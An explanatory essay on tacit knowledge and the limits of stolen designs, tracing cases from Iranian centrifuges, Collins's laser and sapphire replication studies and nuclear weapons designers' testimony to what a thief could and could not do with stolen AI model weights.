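# Tacit knowledge and the limits of stolen designs, from nuclear weapons to AI model weights

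## What tacit knowledge is, and how a weight file differs from a blueprint

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that its holders have not put into words, diagrams or code, and perhaps could not. It spreads mainly through practice and personal contact. Sociologists, historians and intelligence analysts have used the idea to explain why countries and companies that obtained the plans for someone else's technology so often struggled to build it. The same question now comes up about artificial intelligence, where the most valuable thing a thief could take is a file of numbers rather than a plan.

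Iran's gas centrifuges are a small example of how a design can leave out something its users need to know. A gas centrifuge spins a rotor very fast to separate out the kind of uranium that reactors and bombs need. Iran's first machines followed a design that A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had carried off from the European enrichment company Urenco in the 1970s. The engineers had the materials and plenty of written information, yet many of the machines went out of balance and tore themselves to powder. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) reports that the engineers eventually traced the problem to technicians assembling the parts with bare hands. The traces of sweat and skin they left were enough to unbalance a rotor turning at 60,000 to 80,000 revolutions a minute, and wearing fabric gloves solved the problem. The story comes from a television interview with the head of Iran's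 atomic energy agency, who may have tidied it up, but the loss he described, a number of centrifuges and probably some weeks, is modest and believable.

Now suppose a thief copies the weights of a large AI model. Weights are the numbers that a model learned in training, and they produce its behavior when a computer runs it with the right software. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* described the weights of Anthropic's model Claude as a terabyte-sized file, which would fit on a portable drive. The thief doesn't need the skills that went into making the model, because every delicate step took place before the theft and the copy is exact. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the research organization RAND, conclude that whoever holds such a file can run the model and train it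 further at once, with no research of their own. Stealing weights is therefore closer to stealing a working centrifuge than to stealing its blueprint, except that the thief can also make more copies of the weights.

### Knowing more than one can tell

The term "tacit knowledge" goes back to Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. In *The Tacit Dimension*, Polanyi (1966) started from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell." A few years earlier, in *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) had used what became the standard example, a cyclist who keeps her balance without being able to say how and may even hold a completely wrong theory of how she does it.

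Polanyi explains tacit knowledge in terms of attention. A person performing a skill attends to the whole (staying upright, hitting the ball) and only relies on the many small movements that make it up. If she turns her attention to those movements, her performance breaks down. Researchers can film a skill and identify some of its movements, which may help in training, but a pupil who has learned every movement must still work out how to combine them. Teaching works only because the pupil does this herself, discovering something the teacher could not tell her.

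Polanyi found the same structure in recognition. Lists of symptoms are no use to medical students until the students have practiced at the bedside. People recognize a face at a glance but cannot describe it well enough for a stranger to recognize it. Polanyi also cited Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed the American bomb design to the Soviet Union. Fuchs hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognized the man only when he saw a film of him walking.

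Polanyi also had a political reason to emphasize tacit knowledge. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article by Michael Dennis in a CIA journal, recounts that Polanyi feared states would take over the planning of science, and that knowledge too personal for a state to possess made a good argument for leaving scientists alone. Polanyi eventually held that all understanding is tacit, even of a plain sentence. That may be right as philosophy, but it gives little help with theft, because it implies that every document is incomplete and so doesn't distinguish a hard theft from an easy one.

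A narrower pair of definitions is more useful because it separates kinds of knowledge by how they can be passed on, which is what matters to a thief and to the people trying to stop one. In a chapter of *Knowing Machines* written with Graham Spinardi, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie defines explicit knowledge as information or instructions that people can formulate in words or symbols, and can therefore store, copy and send by impersonal means such as documents or computer files. They define tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be)" formulated completely in that way, so impersonal means cannot carry all of it.

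Some knowledge that has not been put into words still could be. Harry Collins's *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) divides tacit knowledge into three kinds.

Relational tacit knowledge is what people could explain if they took the trouble. They may be keeping it secret, or it may not occur to them that the other person needs to hear it. A cook who writes a cake recipe for a friend leaves out that the butter should be soft, because in her kitchen it always is. The Iranian gloves seem to be another example.

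Somatic tacit knowledge is what a person's body can do but the person cannot describe, such as riding a bicycle. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of the book, Collins holds that people could in principle spell out this kind of knowledge too, though the description would do little to help someone learn to ride.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group and its standards. Engineers can build a machine that does much of a master baker's work, but judging whether the loaf is good enough depends on what the people around the baker expect of bread. *Personal or Collective Knowledge* (Taber, 2013) shows how far this view departs from Polanyi's. For Collins, such knowledge is located in society, and the individual lives off it like a parasite. Collins sees no series of steps from current knowledge that would make it explicit, though he allows that some genius may yet find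 one.

Collins points out that relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge all feel the same to a person who lacks them. In each case, the only way forward seems to be to spend time with someone who knows. Real crafts also mix the three, but the differences between them matter greatly to a thief. One more document, or one well-aimed question to an insider, closes a relational gap. A somatic gap takes practice or a machine, and a collective one takes joining the group or recruiting its members. Collins later judged that much of the tacit knowledge of the laser builders who first drew him to the subject had been relational, the kind a thief can most easily pick up.

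### Two predictions about copying

MacKenzie and Spinardi asked whether the world could "uninvent" nuclear weapons if everyone who had built one stopped and the skill died out. Their answer relies on an argument about copying that applies equally to stolen plans.

1. Explicit knowledge is cheap to copy. Duplicating a book or a computer program takes far less work than writing it.
2. Documents do not carry tacit knowledge. A newcomer must either learn it from someone who has it, over a long stretch of shared work, or create it again.
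3. Creating it again need not be any easier than creating it the first time, because no complete set of instructions exists to follow.
4. Making a complicated device takes both kinds of knowledge.

A copier who has the documents but no contact with the people who wrote them should therefore still need much of the original effort in time, staff and failed attempts. The copier should also often end up with a somewhat different product, even when aiming for an exact copy, because they have to develop the skills anew. For example, some archaeologists believe they have recovered the Stone Age skill of shaping flint, but MacKenzie and Spinardi remark that there are limits to how well anyone can tell whether they do it the way their ancestors did.

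If explicit knowledge were enough, anyone with the materials and a full set of plans should be able to build a working copy quickly.

This is hard to test because how long a program takes also depends on its money, its urgency, and the equipment and skills it started with. For that reason, MacKenzie and Spinardi refuse to estimate the effect in years. A later builder also knows, even without a blueprint, that the device can work. That should shorten the time needed to copy it and hide some of the effect of missing tacit knowledge.

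The more serious difficulty is that a copy may be slow only because the stolen papers left out ordinary written knowledge from another trade, such as metallurgy, which other documents could have supplied. MacKenzie and Spinardi consider this possibility for the first atomic bombs and think the historical record is evidence against it, but only tentatively, since the historians who wrote that record were mostly asking other questions. The gloves raise the same doubt, because one line in an assembly manual would have saved the centrifuges. A thief's struggle with incomplete plans therefore shows rather little about knowledge that no one can write down. Stronger evidence comes from cases in which the recipients had nearly everything the makers could have written down and still struggled.

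How useful instructions are also depends on who receives them. People trained in a technical culture like the one that produced them can fill the gaps from their own background, often without noticing, so the same drawings may be enough for one laboratory and nearly worthless to another.

Dennis expects a lack of tacit knowledge to delay a weapons program rather than defeat it. The program will probably have more early failures, spend more money on trial and error and finish later, but a determined state with money and time will probably succeed. He calls the missing knowledge a "show slower".

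### Skills that move into machines

Even perfect measurements would go out of date, because the line between tacit and explicit knowledge moves. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method that copies a chosen stretch of DNA until there is enough to study. When PCR was new, each laboratory that used it depended on one technician with "golden hands", whose training and experience made the reaction work when colleagues could not. Over the years the procedure became standard, and manufacturers built it into an instrument. A laboratory now buys the instrument and trains its staff to operate it, and they don't need to have studied with Kary Mullis, who invented PCR.

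Sociologists of science call it black-boxing when someone builds a skill into a machine or a program so that users no longer need it. Particle accelerators are one example. In the 1930s the physicists around Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley published many papers on the cyclotron, their atom smasher, but builders elsewhere still found they needed one of Lawrence's students. Even Merle Tuve, among the best experimental physicists of the day, brought in a Berkeley graduate to be sure of success. Today a company can buy a sophisticated accelerator for industrial work.

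Evidence for either prediction can therefore go out of date. A finding that copiers in 1949 had to re-create some skill by hand does not settle whether copiers today would, and MacKenzie and Spinardi accept this of their own bomb histories. But this weakens the older evidence less than it may seem to. The laboratory with the PCR instrument no longer needs exceptional manual skill, but it still needs someone with the lesser skill of running the instrument. It also hasn't learned how to make one. The manufacturer keeps that knowledge, so black-boxing helps users but leaves a would-be rival of the manufacturer with about as much to learn as before.

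### Weights, training and inference

AI models take black-boxing a long way, and seeing how requires a rough idea of what their weights do. A modern AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple, connected calculating units. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. A unit multiplies each number it receives by the weight of the connection it came through, then adds up the results. Often it then applies a simple rule, such as replacing any negative total with zero. With inputs of 2 and 3 and weights of 0.5 and 1.5, the total is 5.5. If the second weight were −1, the total would be −2, and this rule would replace it with zero. Large models contain many billions of weights, and their behavior depends on all of them together.

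A training program sets these numbers automatically. It shows the model an example, such as a passage of text with the next word hidden, and compares the model's prediction with the right answer. It then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. In symbols, each weight *w* becomes *w* − η × ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* measures the error, ∂*L*/∂*w* is the rate at which the error changes with that weight, and η is a small step size. The program repeats this over an enormous number of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than a hundred independent experts helped to write, the first and broadest stage of training lasts weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. A further stage refines the model with selected examples and rewards for good answers, and takes a great deal of human labor. Developing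 a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Inference is the use of the finished model. The weights no longer change. Software turns the user's text into numbers and passes them through the model's layers, which produce a score for every word or piece of a word that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Each answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation that training took.

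Writing in the 1990s, MacKenzie and Spinardi called tacit knowledge a major barrier to putting human knowledge into intelligent machines. That was a fair description at the time, when many builders of such machines tried to get experts to state their rules. Training avoids this barrier because the model picks up patterns from examples of what people have written or done, so nobody has to state a rule. Older definitions of tacit knowledge assumed that what people cannot put into words or symbols could not be transferred in a computer file. A weight file can be copied like any other, yet it carries abilities that no one has ever spelled out. Collins would object to calling these abilities knowledge because machines do not share human social life, but a thief needs only the behavior.

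What the file does not hold, for the most part, is the skill of the people who made it. The parameters stem from large investments in data, algorithms and computing power, as RAND's earlier study *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) puts it, and a thief who takes them gets the result of all that spending. How the developers chose the data, or what they did when a training run went wrong, is largely somewhere else. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term algorithmic insights for the techniques and design know-how behind a model, and find them scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, some of them as tacit knowledge in the strict sense. The weights give away a part of this to someone who studies them, but only a part. (Nor is the file the whole of the product that customers use: by the criteria in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), standing instructions,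 filters and reference databases lie outside the model.)

### Run, adapt, rebuild, improve

The buyer of a PCR instrument needs different things from a firm that wants to compete with the instrument's manufacturer. What people who steal weights need also depends on their aim, and it helps to distinguish four aims.

A thief who stole model weights would first try to run the model as it is. The older literature on stolen plans contains little about this aim because nobody can enrich uranium with a drawing. The weights already contain the results of the makers' skill in training. To run them, the thief needs chips, electricity and serving software, the programs that load weights onto chips and run them correctly and fast. Serving a very large model well might still take tacit skills of its own, much as the PCR instrument needs a trained operator.

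A thief can adapt a stolen model, usually by training it further on a smaller set of examples, which is called fine-tuning. The thief might want the model to be better at one specialty or to stop refusing certain requests. Adapting it takes some feel for how training affects a model, but the thief starts from a working product and can test each change within hours or days, which the builders of a bomb could never do.

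Rebuilding means making an equivalent model from scratch. Someone who already has the weights may want to do this to control how the model is made, or to have one that fits different chips. The thief is then in the same position as the Iranian engineers, and both predictions apply. But he has a finished model to measure his attempts against, and he can also train a new model on its outputs, a technique called distillation. The bomb histories are no guide to how much of the original effort this saves, because no bomb was ever used to help build a copy of itself.

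Improving means building a better model than the stolen one. A thief who can only run the stolen model will fall behind as its makers build new ones, so a rival with long-term plans will care most about this aim. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that certain insights are in some respects more valuable for this than any single set of weights. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's judgments of their answers. A spy who learned that technique before its inventors published it would not have brought home a working model, but the spy's employers could have used the technique on every model they trained afterward, if they had the chips, data and engineers to train one.

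## Fieldwork in laboratories that tried to copy a laser and a measurement

The two predictions about copying apply to people who have a design but little contact with its makers. In 1971 Harry Collins, then a master's student in sociology, found physicists in roughly that position. They were trying to build a new kind of laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced the year before. *The TEA Set* (Collins 1974) traced how the skill of building it spread from Canada and the United States to Britain.

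### A laser that nobody built from paper

A gas laser passes electricity through a gas, which absorbs the energy and emits it as light. In the late 1960s many laboratories were trying to get more power by raising the gas pressure. At high pressure, though, electricity tends to jump across the gas in an arc, like a small lightning bolt, instead of spreading evenly as the laser requires. Canadian researchers reached a full atmosphere with the transversely excited atmospheric pressure carbon dioxide laser, or TEA laser, when nobody else had got a gas laser to work above about half an atmosphere. They sent the current across the beam instead of along it, which kept the voltage manageable, and used pulses too short for an arc to build up.

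The TEA laser was small, and its equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, mostly for mirrors and instruments that any laser laboratory would have. Anybody who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days. A shortage of money or staff is therefore unlikely to explain why newcomers struggled.

Collins located seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to, two of them run by the government and five in universities. He found them by asking at each one who else was working on the laser. To see whether he had missed any, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, checked applications for research grants and searched for papers that cited the original articles. The questionnaire turned up three laboratories, the grant applications four and the citation search one, all of which he already knew about. He interviewed members of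 all seven, usually with a tour of the apparatus, and later did the same at the five North American laboratories that had helped bring the technique to Britain.

Collins judged success by whether the laser worked, which was easy to see. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), he recalled that the infrared beam was strong enough to make the laboratory wall smoke.

None of the people Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, though several had tried. Every laboratory that succeeded had learned from another with a working laser, through visits and telephone calls or because somebody went to work there for a while. Collins counted twelve such links, four of which involved a long stay. He also heard of two attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and both failed.

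Attempts often failed even after a visit, and the builders went back with more questions. One group, which entered the field too late for the main sample, built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser. It did not work, they could not find out why, and they gave up. Another British laboratory abandoned its attempt and bought a finished laser from a Canadian firm.

Two details from the laboratories show how a design can be inadequate for someone working from it. The first is the length of an electrical lead. A TEA laser stores charge in a large capacitor and releases it suddenly into the gas through an electrode at the top. Any wire resists a sudden change in current, an effect called inductance, and a longer wire has more of it. For a voltage *V* and an inductance *L*, the current can rise no faster than *V*/*L*, so doubling the inductance halves that limit. This matters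 a great deal in a TEA laser because it depends on very short pulses.

A circuit diagram shows that the capacitor connects to the electrode, but not how far apart to put them. Collins told Physics Today that people who worked from the diagram naturally set the big, heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead too long for the laser to work. People who had visited a successful laboratory had seen a complicated metal framework holding the capacitor up near the electrode, so they built one too. Builders did not yet understand that the lead's inductance mattered. Collins told this story fifty years later, but his original paper has a very similar one, in which a Canadian scientist noticed that another laboratory's laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer. Most people then thought that part insignificant, and the scientist said he noticed it only because of previous experience.

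The second detail is the shape of the electrodes in a later version of the laser. The laboratory that supplied the design gave equations for their curved profile and gave the impression that the machining had to be very exact. One laboratory found the machining impossibly difficult. Another British laboratory cut the shapes roughly from templates and finished them with a file, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked well. Collins estimated that not knowing this wasted perhaps six months and £2,000. The instructions were stricter than necessary, and the reader did not know which requirements to ignore.

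### What people held back and what they didn't know

Some of the gaps were deliberate. The university laboratories saw themselves as competitors. Nobody reported an outright refusal of a visit, but hosts might show only part of the apparatus, or answer every question truthfully and volunteer nothing, knowing that a newcomer would not think to ask about the important parts. One scientist said that he told "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Another, at the Canadian laboratory, said that a published article always contains enough to prove that you have done something, but never enough for anyone else to do it.

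With the transformer and the banister rail, by contrast, the source could not have given the right answer even if he had wanted to. One of the later laser's developers told Collins that he had four conflicting theories of how it worked. Someone in that position can show a visitor the machine, and the visitor may copy the feature that matters without either of them noticing.

This difference matters more to a thief than it did to Collins, who was mainly interested in how knowledge travels. A thief who copied a rival's notebooks would probably learn much of what the rival keeps back in conversation, but nothing about the effect of a long lead if nobody in the laboratory had thought about it. In practice, it is hard for an outsider to tell the two cases apart, since a host who says nothing about a part may be hiding its importance or may not know it. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit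 knowledge*, argues that secrets of this sort make the line between tacit and explicit knowledge less clear than Collins's scheme suggests.

The secrecy also weakens the study as evidence about stolen plans, because failing to build a laser from the early articles is very different from failing with a complete set of the inventor's drawings. Collins reported in 1974 that those articles did little more than claim priority, and some of the physicists thought they would mislead a builder more than help. By 2021, however, he was describing the information in the journals as "very good".

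A later article that Collins mentions came much closer to a full design, with scale drawings, photographs, instructions for making a special cutting tool, and the manufacturers' part numbers. Members of an American university laboratory who had decided to build a laser from it first telephoned its authors to ask whether the tolerances were really correct. After the call they changed the electrodes from aluminium to graphite. Collins did not yet know whether their laser would work. The Canadian inventors gave the firms that bought their patent rights both engineers' drawings and continuing advice, which suggests that they did not expect the drawings to be enough.

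### Repeating a Russian measurement

Thirty years later Collins studied a harder case. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins 2001) follows physicists at the University of Glasgow who spent weeks with a Moscow group and still had trouble repeating its measurement.

The measured quantity was the quality factor, or Q, which describes how long an object keeps ringing after something sets it vibrating. Designers of gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with a very high Q because they ring with a pure tone and add less noise to the signal. For about twenty years, Vladimir Braginsky's team at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire at room temperature. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth in Australia and Glasgow had tried to match this, but until the summer of 1999 none got much above 50 million.

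The experimenters hung a small cylinder of sapphire in a loop of thread or wire inside a vacuum chamber, set it ringing with an electric field, switched the field off, and used a laser to track the vibration as it died away. If a crystal vibrates *f* times a second, the size of the vibration after *t* seconds is its starting size multiplied by e^(−π*ft*/*Q*). The test crystals vibrated about 40,000 times a second, so the vibration would take about 37 minutes to fall by half with a Q of 400 million, and less than five minutes with a Q of 50 million. Energy that leaks into the thread, the clamp or the remaining air makes the ringing stop sooner and the measured Q too low. Few mistakes would make it too high, so a high reading was a fairly reliable sign of success, much like the smoking wall.

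In the summer of 1998 members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow. Soon afterward a Russian physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Nobody measured a high Q on either visit. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow group spent three weeks trying twenty ways of hanging it, but never measured a Q above about 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that this piece was not as good as he had said. He came back in 1999 with another piece, and after another week, with about 90 hours in the laboratory, they measured a Q of over 100 million.

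They got a similar result with sapphire grown in America. This mattered because some Western physicists had suspected that the secret was special Russian crystals, perhaps made for the military, and the Russians had done nothing to discourage the idea. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

Collins used the case to distinguish five ways documents can fall short. He assigned several of the examples to more than one category, so they fit the categories less neatly than they appear to in this list.

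1. Concealed knowledge is what the experimenter keeps back or has no room to print. A paper would be unlikely to report the vacuum used in trial runs. Checkhov accepted a poorer vacuum for these, which halved the pumping time of two and a half hours and allowed many more attempts.
2. Mismatched salience means that the two sides pay attention to different things, so one doesn't think to explain and the other doesn't think to ask. Checkhov hung his crystals on very short threads, which made it less likely that the thread would vibrate in step with the crystal and drain its energy. The Glasgow group had used long ones, like those planned for the full-sized detectors. A diagram in a Russian book did show a short thread, but a reader could easily take it for a simplified sketch.
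3. Ostensive knowledge is what people can point to or demonstrate but cannot get across in words or pictures. The Russians had described the clamp that held the thread and said it was important. Only by watching Checkhov adjust it again and again did the Glasgow group learn how much care it needed.
4. Unrecognized knowledge is a habit that matters although the person who has it doesn't realize this. Collins places the choice of thread partly here. Checkhov supplied a fine Chinese silk, while the Glasgow group had been using steel piano wire, and the reasons why one material did better were only slowly becoming clear to both sides.
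5. Uncognized or uncognizable knowledge is like a native speaker's ability to form correct sentences without knowing how. Collins included it for completeness and found that it played no major part, because both groups had already learned physics in much the same way.

Grease shows how these can mix. Braginsky's book, available in English since 1985, noted that a fatty film such as pork fat was important where the thread touched the crystal. The Glasgow group had been using a laboratory grease. After watching Checkhov, they switched to lard and also to his other method, running the thread across the bridge of the nose or behind the ear. Some people's skin was suitable and other people's was too dry, and the group began to record in its notebooks whose grease was on the thread. The right amount remained a matter of judgment. One experimenter could tell from the faint band left on a crystal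 that there was not quite enough.

Much of this now seems easy to write down, and Collins's own article does so. A reader would learn from it to use short threads, lard and a rough vacuum for trial runs. Even patience, the lesson the Glasgow leader valued most, is partly information. His group used to accept a value after a morning of similar results, whereas Checkhov would go on making tiny changes for days. Collins suggests that experimenters should report how many attempts a result took at first and how many it still takes. Written accounts would not convey the skilled eye for grease, but that is much less than the whole difficulty.

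A few days in Moscow also convinced the Glasgow group that the Russian results were real, though they had not seen a high value there, and this conviction kept them going through months of failure. A thief who has the plans of a bomb that has already exploded doesn't need such reassurance, so the sapphire case may exaggerate what he would lose by having no contact with the designers.

Collins writes that repeating the measurement took "some years of effort", not twenty, and he blames missing tacit knowledge for at least some of the delay. The Cold War had kept the two scientific communities apart, and Western doubts about the result gave people a reason to stop trying.

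### How much the fieldwork can prove

These studies are strong mainly because Collins talked to people while they were still struggling, or soon afterward. He could find out that a lead was too long or a thread too dry, details that official histories rarely record. He could also compare machines that worked with machines that didn't. In *Cracking the Crystal in STS* (Fetz and Collins 2018), he calls the laser study "a very clean result" and says he was lucky to get it.

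Even so, seven British laboratories and one measurement are a small basis for a general rule. Neither study had a control group, and nobody chose at random which laboratories would receive visits and which would rely on paper. The lack of random assignment is a serious problem in the laser study, because nearly every laboratory told Collins that it preferred to give information to people who had something to offer in return. Half of the twelve links grew out of earlier exchanges, and nearly all the rest depended on direct or indirect acquaintance. The laboratories that got help were therefore probably more experienced and better connected to begin with, and might have done better anyway.

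It is also unclear how hard anyone tried to build the laser without help. A physicist who could visit a working laser had little reason to spend two years with the articles. Nobody succeeded from written sources alone in the first eighteen months, but we can't infer that a determined group with no other choice would have failed. Weapons programs with stolen plans are usually in that position.

Collins accepted that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without reading about it. A British defence laboratory and a French one built the more advanced version no more than six months after the Canadians. The sapphire study has a similar exception. In July 1999, weeks after the success in Glasgow, an Australian group briefly reported an independent replication using tungsten wire. These cases fit the prediction that copiers must create the skill again, but they suggest that a good laboratory can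 sometimes do so fairly quickly.

He also warned that his choice of laser builders probably favored his argument. The field was new, so the physicists had not picked up its tricks during their training, and the work was experimental, so their skill was visible in the objects they built.

Larger samples exist in psychology, where failed replications in the 2010s led researchers to repeat many well-known experiments. *A theory and methodology to quantify knowledge* (2019) compared results from one large replication project by how much expertise its organizers had thought each study would require. The repeated effects were spread around a single peak for studies judged to need little or no expertise, but most were close to zero for studies judged to need a moderate amount or more. The original effects had looked much the same in both groups. Replicators who lacked some skill would be expected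 to produce this pattern. But experiments that need a lot of expertise may also give the original researchers more chances to find an effect that isn't there, and the article calls its results preliminary.

These explanations are hard to choose between because a psychology experiment has no obvious sign of success like the smoking wall. Collins had met this difficulty in the 1970s, when he tried to extend his laser study to early gravitational-wave detectors. Physicists disagreed about whether a good detector should be detecting anything, so he couldn't tell who had learned to build one. He called this problem the experimenters' regress, because one needs the right result to judge whether an experiment was done properly, and a properly done experiment to find the right result. Lasers and bombs largely avoid the problem because they have an obvious effect when they work.

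In *Replication After Collins*, Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues (2025) returned to Collins's questions by studying 16 Dutch-funded replication studies, mostly in psychology. They interviewed all 16 lead researchers and about twenty of their colleagues, and observed the work in six of the projects. Many had expected simply to follow the original instructions, but had to ask the original authors what the instructions meant. One researcher said that her team could not have reproduced the analysis without talking to the original authors, even though she thought their paper was good. Experimenters also needed practice. An assistant who had to put volunteers under stress learned a suitably cold manner by copying her supervisor, and others had to get a feel for a sensitive eye-tracking device.

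The researchers had partly answered the regress by agreeing in advance on what would count as a successful replication. This moved many of the arguments to before the data came in but did not end them. In one project with several laboratories, the team agreed on the data but still argued at length about whether they had replicated the original result.

As evidence about copying, this study shares some weaknesses with the earlier ones. Brenninkmeijer and colleagues had no comparison group working without help, and for the article they chose the material most relevant to Collins's ideas. But they describe people working from protocols written in great detail for others to follow, which Collins could hardly have observed in 1971. The manager of a laboratory that took part in several large joint replications told them that even these protocols sometimes needed explaining. He would write to the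 authors or arrange a video call, and they would tell him what he needed to know.

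## Testimony of nuclear weapons designers, and skills their owners lost

Nuclear weapons designers believe that much of what they know could not be conveyed in a document or a video call. Their testimony comes mainly from interviews that MacKenzie and Spinardi held between 1989 and 1991 with nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories, mostly at Los Alamos in New Mexico or Livermore in California. Some had designed weapons, and others ran the computing designers depended on. The interviewers had no security clearance and could not ask about particular weapons, but could ask how designers worked and what knowledge they used.

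Unlike the laser builders Collins visited, the weapons designers had succeeded for decades. They were also describing their own skill, which people often do badly. Like Polanyi's cyclist, they may be right that documents are not enough but wrong about what is missing from them.

### What designers meant by judgment

By the 1980s, nuclear weapons designers seemed to have put most of their knowledge on paper. The work had become routine, and some in the laboratories found it dull. Designers simulated explosions with computer programs called codes, each 100,000 to a million lines long. The physics behind the codes was mostly well established, and the laboratories had always had the fastest computers in the world.

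Designers still did not trust the codes on their own. One told MacKenzie and Spinardi that you "can't even write down all the relevant equations, much less solve them". Another estimated that the codes covered at best 95 percent of what happens in an explosion, and sometimes only half. The laboratories made up for this with nuclear tests, adjusting the numbers they could not work out from theory until a code matched the measurements. They did not use a new code until it reproduced the results of earlier tests. Even then, designers thought a prediction "pretty good" if the energy released came within 25 percent of it. Some weapons fell well short of the prediction for reasons nobody could explain.

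A successful test did not prove a code correct either, because a test mostly measures a total. If a code puts one effect ten units too high and another ten units too low, the total comes out right, and nobody notices the errors until a new design doubles the first effect and leaves the second alone. The designers knew that several models could fit the same test, and that a model that fitted one weapon might be badly wrong for the next. They could not find out which model was right by putting instruments inside the device, because then it would not work.

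Designers filled the gap with what they called judgment, an experienced person's feel for what will work, which parts of a code to believe, and how much it matters that a weapon is old or cold or came out of the factory slightly different. Several described their trade as more of an art than a science. One had tried to put all of it into a classified textbook and gave up because the subject was "too dynamic". Secrecy can't explain this failure, since a classified book could have included anything the author knew. But "too dynamic" may mean only that the subject changes faster than anyone can write, which is a weaker claim than that nobody could put it into words.

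A new designer with a background in the relevant physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One interviewee estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976. Another counted about seventy at the two laboratories, so the figure evidently depends on the standard for "good." By either estimate, a few years of retirements could remove much of the country's experience.

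Newcomers learned by working beside senior designers, who also reviewed their proposals and rejected most of them. Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who moved to Livermore in 1987 to study its scientists, described this training in the Institute for Advanced Study essay *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?* In his view, nuclear tests were also a way to judge designers. Young designers served their apprenticeship by taking a weapon through to a test, and the results helped decide whose opinion counted in the laboratory.

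Manufacturing also required judgment. The thousands of parts in a warhead pick up nicks and scratches, and throwing out every marked part would cost too much, so Livermore's designers had to decide which marks mattered. In the late 1980s they handled 150 to 200 requests for such decisions a month for each type of weapon. Plant workers learned to fill gaps in the written specifications. MacKenzie and Spinardi also heard several reasons why a factory may not make the same thing twice from the same drawings: batches of material differ, suppliers close, new safety rules ban an ingredient, and "improved" parts fail in ways that the old ones did not.

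### Witnesses with an interest

All this testimony came from people who stood to lose if nuclear testing stopped. In 1985 the Soviet Union suspended its tests and challenged the United States to do the same. Gusterson points out that Livermore's main product was the tests themselves, since other plants manufactured the weapons. The laboratory argued that only testing could show whether aging weapons still worked. Its case for testing was stronger if designers relied on a skill that they acquired through testing and that nobody could write down.

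MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that a wish to prevent a test ban and the pride of an elite whose jobs were under threat may have influenced what they heard. They reply that the minority of laboratory staff who favored a ban did not deny the importance of tacit knowledge. The computer specialists did not deny it either, although they might have been expected to argue that good enough codes would be sufficient, and some gave persuasive reasons why codes would not be.

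Ray Kidder, a veteran Livermore designer whom MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed, was the laboratory's one public dissenter on testing. He told Congress that the country could keep its weapons reliable without tests, but he proposed to do this by relying on the judgment of experienced designers and remaking weapons as they aged. So even he thought their judgment was essential. This makes the reply fairly convincing, although everyone it cites had spent a career in the same few laboratories and may have picked up the same view of the work.

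Later events weakened some of the designers' testimony more than the rest. Congress halted testing in 1992. In May 1993 the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, brought the laboratory directors to Washington to argue for more tests in front of three physicists who opposed further testing, including Kidder. Gusterson interviewed ten of the people present, and all said the meeting went badly for the directors. On the second afternoon one director offered to keep the weapons reliable without tests if the laboratories got as much money as before. The Stockpile Stewardship program that followed started at $4.5 billion a year and later grew to more than $8 billion. Within a decade Livermore had dropped its insistence that testing was essential and maintained that the weapons could do without it.

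The laboratories' claim about testing therefore looks like a poor guide to what designers needed, but their claim about judgment held up better. Senior managers kept telling Gusterson that the weapons' reliability depended on expert judgment, which laboratory experiments and supercomputers would now train in place of tests. They still had a reason to say so, because the need for judgment justified the new budget as well as the old one, but the claim did not depend on which program was being funded.

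A harder objection to answer is that most of the interviewees had spent their careers on highly refined weapons. Military demands for small, light warheads had pushed designs "near the cliff", where a slight change can ruin performance, and the interviewees all agreed that such designs called for judgment. One source thought the physics of simpler, bulkier weapons "quite forgiving". MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that their interviews may not apply to simple designs, and they turn to the record of national bomb programs for those. The testimony is good evidence of what it takes to stay at the front of a mature technology, but much weaker evidence of what a newcomer would need to build a crude weapon.

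### Could the world forget how to build a bomb?

MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if design depends on judgment, nuclear weapons could in a sense be "uninvented" once nobody with that judgment was left. They thought this might happen if all design and production stopped for perhaps two generations.

MacKenzie and Spinardi expected missing skills to slow a return to nuclear weapons but not make it impossible. The delay might give inspectors time to discover a new program, especially if it also had to produce its own fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. They gave several reasons not to overstate even this obstacle. Later builders would know that a bomb could be built, and they could learn some of the skills from nuclear power or from work with conventional explosives. They might also settle for a crude weapon and avoid most of the difficulties. Nobody was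 known to have tried that route, so MacKenzie and Spinardi could not rule it out. Their interviewees were also more confident that written knowledge would be enough for the step from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb.

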